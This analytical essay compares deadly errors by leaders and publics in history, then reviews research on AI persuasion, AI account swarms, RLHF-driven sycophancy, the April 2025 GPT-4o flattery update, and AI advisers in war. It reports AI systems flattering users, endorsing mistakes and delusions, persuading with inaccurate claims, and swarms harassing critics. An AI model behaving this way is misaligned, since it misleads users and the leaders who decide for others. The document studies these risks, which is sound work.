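The cases differ in whether the error created the danger or blocked the response to an existing one, and in whether the public or a few powerful people were mistaken.

| Case | Who was mistaken | What the error did | Deaths it may explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, 1959–61 | Mao and other central leaders | Turned poor harvests into a famine and delayed relief | About 5–19 million, including delays that honest reports would not have prevented |
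| South Africa, 2000–05 | The president and his government | Blocked treatment in an existing epidemic | About 227,000–503,000 |
| Rwanda, 1994 | Part of the public, misled by leaders | Added killers to a campaign that leaders had organised | Perhaps 50,000–100,000 or more; disputed |
| Soviet Union, 1941 | Stalin | Blocked preparation for an attack | Unknown |
| United States, 2021–22 | Millions of individuals | Blocked protection from an existing epidemic | Up to about 232,000 |

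The Rwandan figure assumes that the station accounted for the same share of deaths as of perpetrators.

China is the only case in which error was the main cause of the danger. The harvest fell, but the countryside still had enough food, and people starved because the government took grain from the wrong places. In South Africa, the Soviet Union and the United States, the virus or the enemy army already existed and the error made it deadlier. Rwanda fits neither description well, because the leaders who planned the genocide knew what they were doing and lies helped them recruit.

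Mistakes by a few powerful people did more damage than mistakes by the public, at least where there are estimates to compare. One reason is that a leader's mistake affects everyone at once. Most American adults took the vaccine whatever their neighbours thought. But South Africans who understood HIV still could not get drugs from public clinics that didn't have them. Another reason is that leaders can punish people who disagree. Mao and Stalin did this so effectively that their officials told them what they wanted to hear. If these cases are any guide, AI is most dangerous when it misleads the people who make decisions for everyone else, or helps them silence their critics.

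These five disasters may be a poor guide because they were chosen for ending badly. Leaders often ignore good advice, and the result is usually a failed policy or a lost election, so nobody can tell from these cases how often a serious error leads to mass death. Powerful leaders may also seem important partly because of which disasters become famous. None of the cases involved AI, so they show that errors can kill millions without it, but not how much it would add to the risk.

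### Democracy, a free press and famine

The economist Amartya Sen has proposed democracy as a general remedy for the kind of failure that occurred in China. In *Development as Freedom* (1999), he claims that no famine has ever taken place in a functioning democracy. A free press reports hunger early, and leaders who must win elections have a strong reason to respond. China is one of his main examples, and he writes that at the height of the famine the authorities believed they had 100 million tonnes more grain than they did. India, by contrast, has had no famine on a comparable scale since independence in 1947.

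The broad pattern supports him. Meng and colleagues note that more than 60% of famine deaths in the twentieth century occurred in non-market economies, including the Soviet Union in 1932–33 and North Korea in the 1990s. But these countries had central planning as well as dictatorship and a controlled press. In China, state control of grain removed the prices that would have revealed the shortage and the private trade that might have relieved it. So the pattern can't show how much difference a free press alone would have made.

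Olivier Rubin's *The Merits of Democracy in Famine Protection* (2009) discusses possible counterexamples to Sen's claim from the Indian state of Bihar in 1966–67, Malawi in 2002 and Niger in 2005, all of which had elected governments. Defenders of Sen can reply that these food crises killed far fewer people than the great famines, or that the democracies didn't function well. The second reply makes the claim impossible to disprove if a famine is itself taken as proof that a democracy wasn't functioning. The weaker claim that democracies rarely suffer famines that kill millions is easier to defend.

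Sen has never claimed that democracy prevents every kind of avoidable death. He and Jean Drèze calculated in *Hunger and Public Action* (1989) that India's ordinary death rate was so much higher than China's that the extra deaths exceeded the toll of China's famine every eight years or so. Indian newspapers and opposition parties reacted strongly to the threat of famine, but paid much less attention to people who died a few at a time from poverty and poor health care.

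South Africa under Mbeki had a similar problem. It held free elections, its newspapers reported the dispute over HIV drugs, and its highest court ruled against the government. Yet in 2004 Mbeki's party won re-election with almost 70% of the vote. People with AIDS usually died years after infection, and voters had many other reasons to support the party that had ended apartheid. Press freedom and elections helped campaigners go to court and keep pressing the government, but they worked too slowly to save several hundred thousand people. In the United States, voters could not have prevented most of the deaths by replacing the government, because it was already urging people to get vaccinated.

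## Mass persuasion by AI

RTLM sent the same broadcast to every Rwandan listener and couldn't answer anyone who doubted it. An AI system can hold a separate conversation with each person and answer their objections, and one operator can run huge numbers of these conversations at once. Experiments show that such conversations change people's opinions, and AI now does this better than skilled human persuaders in text chats. It is much less clear how many people would listen outside an experiment, how long the changes would last, and how far rival persuaders would cancel each other out.

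### How researchers measure persuasion

In a typical experiment, people rate their agreement with a political statement on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers then randomly assign each person to a treatment group, which talks with an AI system instructed to argue for the statement, or a control group, which talks with one about a neutral topic. Afterwards everyone rates the statement again. Researchers need the control group because people's answers drift a little even when nobody has tried to persuade them. If average agreement rises from 50 to 60 in the treatment group and from 50 to 51 in the control group, the effect is 9 percentage points.

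A 9-point average shift could mean that everyone moved by 9 points, or that a few people moved a long way while the rest stayed put. It doesn't mean that 9% of people changed sides, so some researchers also count how many people went from opposing a statement to supporting it.

The effect is also an average over very different conversations. *What is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (2026) points out that two chats with the same opening message soon diverge, because the chatbot responds to what each person writes. An experiment can therefore measure the effect of talking with a particular chatbot, but it cannot easily isolate the effect of any one argument.

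### AI against expert persuaders

Most early experiments compared AI with ordinary online workers. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared it with much stronger opponents, in four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people. The researchers preregistered all four, publishing their plans before collecting data so that they couldn't quietly pick the most flattering analysis afterwards.

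In three of the experiments, people discussed one of ten British policy issues by text for a median of 14 minutes. Their partner was either a person or a leading AI model, such as Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4, and the researchers didn't tell them which. AI moved opinions by about 13 points.

| Human persuaders | Preparation | Effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
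| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants | About 3 hours of live practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters, including 4 world champions | Chose the issues; about 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | About 8 more hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| 19 professional canvassers | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 | 5.9 |

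Everyone except the ordinary workers competed for prizes of up to £1,000. AI also persuaded 48% of the people who initially opposed the statement to support it, compared with 24–34% for the different groups of human persuaders.

The coaching tool let the debaters read the instructions of the AI that had beaten them and practise against it. They could also see how far each of their own conversations had moved opinion, and what the AI would have written in their place. Afterwards, they made about 54% more factual claims per conversation but moved opinion by only about one point more, which could easily be chance.

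AI lost its lead over the coached debaters only when the researchers limited it to human speed and message length. The estimated difference was then 0.0 points, with a margin of error of about 1.7 points. Without those limits, AI replied in less than a second with about 294 words, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54. The limits cut AI's checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that AI's advantage comes largely from the volume of information it can supply. This is plausible, because the groups that made more claims were also more persuasive, whether they were human or AI. But the limits also shortened AI's messages and made people wait, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the claims.

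The contest may have favored AI in some ways. The human persuaders couldn't paste in prepared text or start typing while they waited for a reply, and they didn't know the people they were trying to persuade. A friend, a doctor or a good speaker in the same room might do better.

The fourth experiment measured donations. People talked with either AI or one of 18 canvassers about Save the Children, a charity for which the canvassers' firm had raised money for years. Each person could then give away any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a control group, people gave about 7 pence more after talking with a canvasser and 21 pence more after talking with AI.

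### Persuasiveness and accuracy

Methods that make AI more persuasive can also make it less accurate. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 language models with 76,977 people in Britain on 707 political issues. Telling the AI to present plenty of facts and evidence worked best, with a persuasive effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for simply telling it to be as persuasive as possible. Storytelling and appeals to the listener's moral values worked less well.

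Extra training also made models more persuasive. In one method, an AI system drafted at least 12 possible replies at each turn, and a second system, trained on more than 56,000 earlier conversations, picked the one it predicted would change the listener's opinion most. This raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with one version of the far larger GPT-4o. A propagandist therefore doesn't need the best models, and the safeguards that large AI companies build into their products won't stop someone who runs a small model privately.

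The researchers used another AI system to check 466,769 factual claims from the conversations, after comparing a sample of its ratings with those of professional fact-checkers. It rated 81% of the claims as accurate. But when GPT-4o was told to concentrate on facts and evidence, its accuracy fell from 78% to 62%. The researchers estimated that an AI combining the most persuasive settings would shift opinions by about 16 points, and that about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

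The false claims seem to result from the models saying so much, and don't seem to be what changes people's minds. When the researchers told one model to invent information, it made more false claims but did not become more persuasive. This is only partly reassuring, because listeners didn't notice the errors. In the later contest with human experts, people who heard a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to feel that their partner had lied.

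AI persuasion can weaken the link between being convinced and being right. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that paid quiz takers for correct answers and paid human persuaders for steering them to a particular answer, which was sometimes wrong. Other quiz takers faced the AI model Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead. They chose the answer Claude recommended 89% of the time when it was right and 46% of the time when it was wrong, compared with 85% and 35% for human persuaders. Quiz takers were therefore about 1.9 times as likely to agree with Claude when it was right as when it was wrong, compared with 2.4 times for a person. They agreed with the AI more often, but their agreement was weaker evidence that the answer was correct. Quiz takers followed Claude less as the quiz went on, which didn't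 happen with human persuaders.

Personalisation has mattered less than many people feared. In the 2025 study of political issues, Hackenburg and colleagues gave some models each person's initial opinion and reasons, and trained others on data that included age, gender and party. Personalisation added only about 0.4 points on average. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts* (Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested single messages and found no significant overall advantage from telling GPT-4 to write like a supporter of the reader's own party. With or without that instruction, its messages matched or beat those of professional political consultants. None of these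 experiments tested an AI system that could draw on months of conversation with someone, and the results for such a system could be different.

### Voters, petitions and lasting change

People's views of well-known politicians move less than their views on policy. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes an experiment by Lin and colleagues in which more than 2,300 Americans chatted with an AI that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 presidential election. The conversations moved people about 2–3 points towards the AI's candidate on a 100-point scale. Likely Trump voters moved 3.9 points towards Harris after about six minutes, roughly four times the average effect of political advertisements according to AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*. Similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland found larger effects.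 A shift in preference doesn't necessarily change a vote, since someone who moves from 20 to 24 on the scale still prefers the same candidate.

AI can also get people to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI systems urge people to sign real petitions with their own names and email addresses, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament. The share who signed rose by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. The methods that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures, and a focus on facts about the issue worked least well. The signatures AI gained came mainly from people who already supported the cause, although it changed opinions mainly among people who hadn't.

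AI could therefore do harm without changing anyone's mind, by encouraging people who already hold an extreme view to act on it. RTLM's assurances that killers would go unpunished may have worked partly this way. But signing a petition takes a minute and requires no sacrifice, so these results don't show that AI can talk many people into anything dangerous.

Most of the change in opinion fades. In the 2025 study of political issues, 36–42% of the effect remained after a month, and in Lin's experiment about a third did. The researchers who had compared AI with human experts contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations. Among those who responded, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the charity conversations, neither AI nor the canvassers had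 a detectable effect on a new decision about whether to donate.

### Groups of AI accounts

Persuasion can also work by making an opinion look popular. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) describes groups of AI-controlled accounts that keep their own identities and memories, pursue a common goal and adapt to people's reactions with little human supervision. Older automated accounts often posted the same text at the same time, which made them easier to catch. Accounts in a swarm can each write differently, make friends in a community and stay there for months.

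A reader who sees fifty strangers agree will probably treat them as many separate pieces of evidence. If one operator controls all fifty accounts, together they are hardly better evidence than a single account, but the reader can't correct for this without knowing the accounts are connected.

There is some experimental evidence that a group persuades better than an individual. *Is Two Better than One?* (2019) describes a study in which three good arguments were more persuasive from three people than from one, but three weak arguments were less persuasive from three. *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025) found that 480 people in Japan were more easily persuaded when a second AI agent in the chat appeared to be persuaded first. Neither result shows how thousands of accounts would affect public opinion, and Schroeder and colleagues say that the harms they describe depend on how platforms,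 media and governments respond.

Schroeder and colleagues' own historical example shows how hard it is to reach the public. During Russia's campaign on Twitter before the 2016 US election, 1% of users saw 70% of the content, and researchers found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues argue that people ran that campaign and that AI would remove the limits on its cost and speed. But more content would not by itself reach the other 99% of users, so the danger depends on whether AI swarms can join communities that the earlier campaign never reached. In July 2026, roughly 1,200 agents organised themselves during an OpenAI evaluation, which shows that AI systems can coordinate on a large scale, but those agents weren't trying to persuade a human audience.

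A swarm might do more damage by silencing people than by persuading them. Schroeder and colleagues warn that thousands of accounts could harass a journalist or whistleblower until they withdraw from public life, with each message looking like spontaneous anger. That would stop someone who had noticed an error from reporting it. Swarms could also spread doubt about courts, statistics offices and election officials. Some operators might not mind getting caught, because people who know that swarms exist start to suspect real people too.

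### From the laboratory to a population

A large effect in an experiment can become a very small one across a country. Suppose, purely hypothetically, that a campaign gets 10% of the population to talk with its AI, and that these conversations move opinions by 8 points on average. That is 0.8 points across the whole population. If half the change persists until it matters, 0.4 points remain. If rival campaigns cancel half of that, the net shift is 0.2 points:

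10% × 8 points × ½ × ½ = 0.2 points

Nobody knows the right values for these inputs. Assuming that half the effect persists is generous for outcomes many months later. If only 14% persists, as in the follow-up after five to ten months, the net shift is about 0.06 points. A campaign that talks to voters in the last week before an election would lose much less of its effect. The amount of cancellation is even harder to guess, because most experiments expose people to only one side. The net shift might be zero if both campaigns were equally effective, and it would double to 0.4 points if only one side had persuasive AI.

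The biggest obstacle may be getting people to talk with a chatbot at all. For *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) bought advertisements on Meta's platforms that offered people $1 to talk with one. Of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement, 73 (less than 1%) wrote at least two messages. Reaching 1% of the population instead of 10% would cut the hypothetical shift from 0.2 points to 0.02.

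A shift of 0.2 percentage points would matter in a very close election. If 0.2% of voters switch from one candidate to the other, the margin changes by 0.4 points. In 2000 George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes out of almost six million, or less than 0.01%. A small average shift could also include a large change among a few people who are ready to use violence.

On most other questions, changing a small share of people's minds would matter little. Tens of millions of Americans refused Covid-19 vaccines, which may explain up to about 232,000 deaths. If persuasion led another 0.2% of adults to refuse, about half a million people, a few thousand of them would die at the same death rate. This would be a serious harm, but hundreds of times smaller than a catastrophe. To cause a million deaths, persuasion would have to be far more effective than in this example, or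 change a decision that affects everyone, such as who governs and whether they go to war.

### Paid attention and willing users

The usual objection to these experiments is that researchers paid people for their attention. Most people would ignore a stranger's political message or leave after a sentence, so effects outside the laboratory could be much smaller. Chen and colleagues asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how much of an advertisement's effect in a survey experiment would survive on YouTube. The median answer was 14%, with a range of 1% to 60%. If 14% of the effect of AI conversations survived, the 8 points in the hypothetical example would become about 1, and the net shift would be about 0.03 points.

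The same uncertainty affects claims that AI persuasion is cheaper than advertising. Chen and colleagues estimate that AI costs $48–74 for each additional supporter, compared with $100 for video advertisements. They assumed that advertisements keep only 1% of their laboratory effect, the lowest of the experts' answers, while AI conversations keep all of theirs. With the median answer of 14%, an additional supporter from advertising would cost about $7. Running the chatbot cost about five cents per conversation, so AI has made the conversation itself very cheap but hasn't done the same for getting people's attention.

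The reply is that people now start conversations with AI themselves, without being paid to. Hundreds of millions of people use chatbots every week, sometimes to discuss politics. These conversations can change opinions even if no one intends it. In *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), people who talked aloud with an AI that had no instructions to persuade them changed their opinions by up to about one point on a scale from −5 to 5. People also don't seem to resist much just because they are talking to a machine. Chen and colleagues found no significant difference between a chatbot that called itself an AI and one that claimed to be human. According to *The persuasive power of large language models* (2026), labelling an AI with a national origin made no detectable difference to how people argued with it.

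This answers much of the objection about reach, but it changes who can persuade. A political campaign can't easily insert its arguments into someone's private conversation with a chatbot, but the company that runs the chatbot can, and so can a government that controls the company. Suppose such a chatbot talks about politics with 40% of the population, moves them by only 2 points and has no effective rival. If half the change persists, the net shift is 0.4 points, twice as much as in the campaign example. Regular use might increase the effect or renew it as it fades, but researchers haven't established whether the effects of repeated conversations accumulate.

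People can become more resistant to AI persuasion. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that a short warning before the conversation helps. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* finds that AI is less persuasive when people think it is politically biased. In that experiment, though, ChatGPT was arguing for the view most economists hold, to correct people's mistakes about economics. The suspicion that protects people from a misleading AI also makes them less likely to believe an accurate one.

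## AI systems that tell users what they want to hear

Users come to a sycophantic AI system and it confirms what they already think, so unlike a propagandist, it doesn't have to find an audience or change anyone's mind. In experiments, sycophantic AI makes people more certain that they are right and less willing to make up after a quarrel. It is much less clear whether these effects make society as a whole worse at correcting its errors.

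### Why training produces agreement

A language model first learns from a huge amount of text. Companies then usually train it on people's judgements of its answers, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Raters compare two answers to the same question and choose the one they prefer. A second system, the reward model, learns to predict their choices and gives every answer a score. The company then adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. If raters too often choose answers that agree with the user, the reward model scores agreement too highly, and this last stage makes the language model more likely to agree.

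Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this happens. In the simplest case, all answers that endorse a user's mistake beat all answers that correct it by the same margin, and their result reduces to one line:

Odds of endorsing the mistake after training = odds before × e^(pressure × margin)

Here "pressure" means how strongly the training favours high scores. Suppose a model endorses a certain mistake 30% of the time before this stage, and endorsing it scores one point more than correcting it. A pressure of 1 raises the rate to 54%, and a pressure of 2 raises it to 76%. If correcting the mistake scores higher, the same training makes the model less sycophantic. Training also has little effect on a model that almost never endorsed the mistake beforehand.

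Shapira and colleagues tested how often publicly available reward models score agreement above correction, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they generated and scored 64 replies that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it. Endorsement had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. When they had a model draft several replies and kept the highest-scoring one, more drafts led to more sycophancy on those questions and less on the others. Correction therefore scored higher on most questions, though the reward models that large AI companies use privately may differ.

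Raters may prefer an agreeable answer because it seems kinder, or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues suspect that shared mistakes are the biggest problem when the person who asked the question also rates the answer, as with a chatbot's thumbs-up button, though they haven't tested this. A model can learn from such biased ratings to agree with whoever is asking, whichever side of a debate they are on.

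Training a model to be friendlier can have a similar effect. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* compares models before and after such training. The models answer each question both with and without a user's wrong belief attached, which separates errors caused by that belief from those the model would have made anyway.

Companies also have a commercial reason to tolerate chatbots that agree with users, because they gain when users come back. *Characterizing the spiral*, a paper on delusions associated with AI, cites research by Moore and colleagues in which conversations tended to continue when chatbots endorsed users' delusions. This is only a correlation, and people with strong delusions may talk for longer anyway.

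### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT‑4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

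The update combined several changes that had looked useful separately, including one that added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals that guided training. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It called this an early assessment, and outsiders can't verify it without the training data.

Before the release, OpenAI's standard evaluations of the update looked good, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process and went ahead. The user trial was very unlikely to catch the problem, because it measured whether people liked the answers, and people like answers that agree with them.

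The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see a problem and gave the model new instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It later promised to test for sycophancy before releases and to block a release over behaviour problems even when user trials look good.

Correction was fast in this case, but the change was sudden and easy to notice. If a model became slightly more agreeable with each update, users would have no obvious moment to complain, and they might prefer the newer version in each trial.

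### What agreeable AI does to its users

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how often 11 AI models approved of what users had done or planned to do. When people asked for ordinary advice, human advisers approved 39% of the time, and the AI models approved much more often. The researchers also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. They chose only posts where the forum had judged the poster to be at fault, but the models still sided with the poster in 51% of cases. When given statements about harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature, the models approved 47% of the time.

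Cheng and colleagues then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a conflict and read a reply that either approved of their behaviour or criticised it. In the third, they discussed a real conflict of their own in an eight-turn chat with an AI that was either sycophantic or not. The sycophantic version approved of users' actions about as often as leading commercial models did. Afterwards, participants rated from 1 to 7 how right they thought they were and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologising.

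| Experiment | Participants | Effect on feeling in the right | Effect on willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, with warm or neutral wording | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, with the reply credited to a person or an AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The live chat was the most realistic test and had the smallest effects. Neither the wording nor the supposed author significantly affected either judgement, although participants trusted a reply more when they thought a person had written it. When writing to the other person in the conflict, 75% of participants who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received approval.

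Participants nevertheless rated the sycophantic replies as better and were 13% more willing to return for similar advice, which gives companies a reason to keep their models agreeable. Many described the AI as "objective" or "fair" when it had only repeated their own view, which suggests that users won't discount its agreement as they would a flatterer's.

The main weakness is that the experiments compared approval with criticism and had no neutral group, so they can't show how much of the difference came from approval making people more stubborn and how much from criticism making them think again. The experiments also measured what people said immediately afterwards, not whether those people later apologised.

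*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments on political subjects, with 3,285 participants and a neutral group. Hedrih (2026) describes their designs in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans talked with GPT-4o about gun control or, in the control group, about cats and dogs. The researchers told some of the gun-control chatbots to validate the user's view, told others to challenge it, and gave the rest no instructions. The second experiment repeated this with 1,019 people, who talked with the newer GPT-5 about abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

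*What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports that a validating chatbot made people's attitudes 2.68 percentage points more extreme and raised their certainty by 4.04 points. A challenging chatbot made attitudes 2.28 points less extreme. GPT-4o without instructions had no significant effect on extremity, so a model that readily approves of a user's conduct in a quarrel doesn't necessarily make their political views more extreme.

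The third experiment, with 1,183 people, tested the effects of facts and validation separately. Chatbots that gave one-sided facts made attitudes more extreme, while validation without facts mainly made the conversation more enjoyable. Participants saw the validating chatbots as unbiased and the challenging ones as highly biased. A user who is wary of flattery could therefore still be misled by a list of true facts that all support one side.

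*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) explains mathematically how that happens. Suppose someone has to guess the rule behind some numbers and suspects "even numbers that go up by two", when the real rule is "any numbers that go up". A sycophantic AI offers 8, 10, 12 as an example. This fits both rules, so it doesn't expose the mistake. An example such as 3, 7, 20 would expose it, because it fits only the real rule. Batista and Griffiths also ran an experiment in which people received number sequences from different AI systems. Those who used a GPT model with its ordinary settings became 5.4 points more confident on average between the first round and the third.

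### Sycophancy in newer models

Cheng and colleagues published their measurements in March 2026, but they tested older models, including GPT-4o and members of the Llama 3 family. Their results therefore can't show whether sycophancy has fallen in the models people use now. A fair comparison would put the same questions to old and new models and count the same behaviour in both.

Tests also differ in what they count as sycophancy. Iyer describes SycEval, which found sycophancy in 58% of interactions with three models on mathematics and medicine. But that test counts a model as sycophantic when it gives way to a user's objection, even if the user is right. A lower score could mean that a model had become more honest or more stubborn about its own mistakes.

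There are reasons to expect some improvement. OpenAI has committed to testing for sycophancy, and Shapira and colleagues show mathematically how a company could stop training from increasing sycophancy by subtracting a penalty, no larger than necessary, from the scores of answers that endorse a false belief. This method requires a reliable way to detect agreement, though, and a model might learn to agree in ways the detector misses, such as leaving out inconvenient facts. Cheng and colleagues doubt that companies will solve the problem without outside pressure as long as users prefer agreement.

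### What an echoing adviser's agreement is worth

Suppose an adviser is right 90% of the time when it answers honestly, but simply echoes the user half the time. If the user is right, the adviser agrees whenever it echoes and in 90% of the remaining cases, which is 95% of the time overall. If the user is wrong, it agrees whenever it echoes and in 10% of the remaining cases, or 55% overall. The likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly the agreement supports the user's view, is therefore:

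0.95 / 0.55 ≈ 1.7

A user who thinks the adviser is always honest multiplies the odds of being right by 9 (0.9 divided by 0.1) each time it agrees. After three independent agreements, this user has multiplied the odds by 729, but the agreements justify multiplying them by only about 5. Someone who began with a hunch that had a 10% chance of being right would end up about 99% sure, instead of about 36%.

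The adviser's disagreement is still strong evidence that the user is wrong. The adviser disagrees with a wrong user 45% of the time and with a right user 5% of the time, a ratio of 9, the same as for an honest adviser. But it disagrees half as often as an honest adviser, so a user who is wrong has about a 17% chance of hearing three agreements in a row, compared with 0.1% from an honest adviser.

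Asking again helps even less if the answers aren't independent. Suppose the adviser echoes a particular user in either all three answers or none. Three agreements then have a combined ratio of about 1.7, no better than a single agreement. This is probably closer to what happens when someone asks the same chatbot a slightly reworded question.

At the assumed rate of echoing, a user who is wrong hears agreement 55% of the time, close to the 51% that Cheng and colleagues measured for personal advice in the Reddit posts. But real users seem to give each agreement far less weight than this imaginary user does. Their certainty rose by about 4 points in the political experiments, while the imaginary user's rose from 50% to almost 100%. The greater danger may come from long use. The United Nations University's *The echo chamber in your pocket* describes a model in which even a perfectly rational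 user can become convinced of something false. The user suggests an idea, the AI affirms it, and the user returns with a bolder version, which the AI also affirms.

### From private agreement to collective error

Disagreement is one of the main ways people discover that they are wrong. Sycophantic AI systems could prevent this by telling each side afterwards that it was right.

Suppose a miller puts a new preservative in his flour and thinks it is as likely to be safe as not. He asks the echoing adviser three times, it agrees each time that the preservative is safe, and he comes to believe the odds of that are 729 to 1. A doctor who is right 90% of the time then warns him that the preservative is destroying people's livers. Her warning should divide his odds by 9, to 81 to 1, which leaves him almost 99% sure the preservative is safe, so he keeps using it. If he had given the adviser's agreement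 its proper weight, the same warning would have lowered his confidence to about 36%, and he would have had good reason to stop.

The doctor may ask the same AI adviser and be told that her suspicion is correct. If she and the miller both tell an official that the AI supports them, the official learns little from either claim. False beliefs can therefore survive even though the people who hold them keep meeting others who know better.

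*When the market asks no price* reports that in ELEPHANT, a test of social sycophancy, models affirmed both parties to a moral conflict in 48% of cases. Cheng and colleagues found that sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view. Their participants also became less willing to apologise or make changes, steps that often get two people talking again.

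The claim that stubborn individuals would make a society correct fewer errors rests mostly on reasoning. Cheng and colleagues questioned only one party to each conflict, so their results don't show whether two people who had both consulted a sycophantic AI would fail to settle their differences. Rathje and colleagues measured attitudes after short conversations but didn't have participants then argue with political opponents. A more informative experiment would give both sides of a dispute either an agreeable adviser or an honest one, let them negotiate, and count how many reached an accurate conclusion.

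Some institutions should withstand AI sycophancy better than others. A court can reach a verdict even when both parties are certain they are right, because a judge decides and can enforce the decision. Scientists often have to persuade reviewers who don't share their hopes for a theory. The risk is greater where people must change their own minds, as when they decide whether to take a vaccine, and greater still where one flattered leader decides for everyone. Other influences make people's opinions more alike, which works against the effect of sycophancy, so that effect could be weaker across a whole population than experiments on individuals suggest.

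## AI advisers to leaders in war and crisis

A faulty AI adviser is most dangerous when its user makes decisions for everyone else, as a head of government or a military commander does. War also leaves little time to correct that person's mistakes. Armed forces can carry out an order within hours, before any newspaper or court learns what evidence it was based on, and a missile strike cannot be reversed.

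Even a small change in one leader's thinking can therefore lead to many deaths. Suppose an AI adviser raises the chance that a president starts a war from 1% to 2%, and the war would kill five million people. The expected number of deaths rises by 50,000, though the war would actually kill either no one, because it never started, or five million people.

### How leaders and armed forces use AI

Some leaders say openly that they consult chatbots. Ulf Kristersson, then Sweden's prime minister, told the newspaper Dagens Industri in August 2025 that he used AI quite often, if only for a second opinion. *AI in government?* (Danh, 2025) quotes him as asking what others had done and whether "we think the complete opposite". After critics objected, his spokesperson replied that he did not use sensitive information, according to UNN's *We didn't vote for ChatGPT*.

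Later that year Major General William Taylor, the acting commander of the US Eighth Army in South Korea, told DefenseScoop that "Chat and I are really close lately". The Blaze reported that he used AI for decisions that affected his troops. Small Wars Journal (2026), which argues that AI is no replacement for a commander's staff, says he mentioned using it to predict supply shortages and make personal decisions. Forecasting supplies is very different from deciding whether to attack, but people who rely on a chatbot for small questions may also turn to it in a crisis.

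Armed forces already use other kinds of AI in combat. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes the American Maven Smart System, which combines data from many sources and helps identify targets. In the 2026 war against Iran, US Central Command reportedly used it to give senior commanders information within minutes that had once taken hours or days. In earlier use, twenty people with Maven performed about as well as a targeting cell in the Iraq war that had needed more than 2,000 support staff. Ukraine uses similar systems to combine battlefield data, and Israel has used them to recommend targets in Gaza. A targeting system can be wrong even if it may have little opportunity to flatter its users, and a team of twenty is less likely than a staff of 2,000 to include someone who notices the error.

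Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) points out that AI may still shape the assessments and options that reach those humans. A president could keep this promise and still order a nuclear strike because an AI system had mistaken a military exercise for an attack.

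### Flattery, poor calibration and a bias towards escalation

If a rival country moves troops towards the border, the president has to decide what to ask, judge what the rival intends and choose a response. A faulty AI adviser could distort any of these steps.

A sycophantic AI adviser accepts the assumptions in a leader's question. If a president asks how to answer "the attack they are preparing", it responds as if an attack is coming. The same adviser would reassure a president who was sure the troops were only on exercise. Sycophancy therefore pushes leaders further in whatever direction they already lean. A government could test for it by giving the adviser the same evidence several times, each time with a different opinion from the president, and checking whether its assessment changes.

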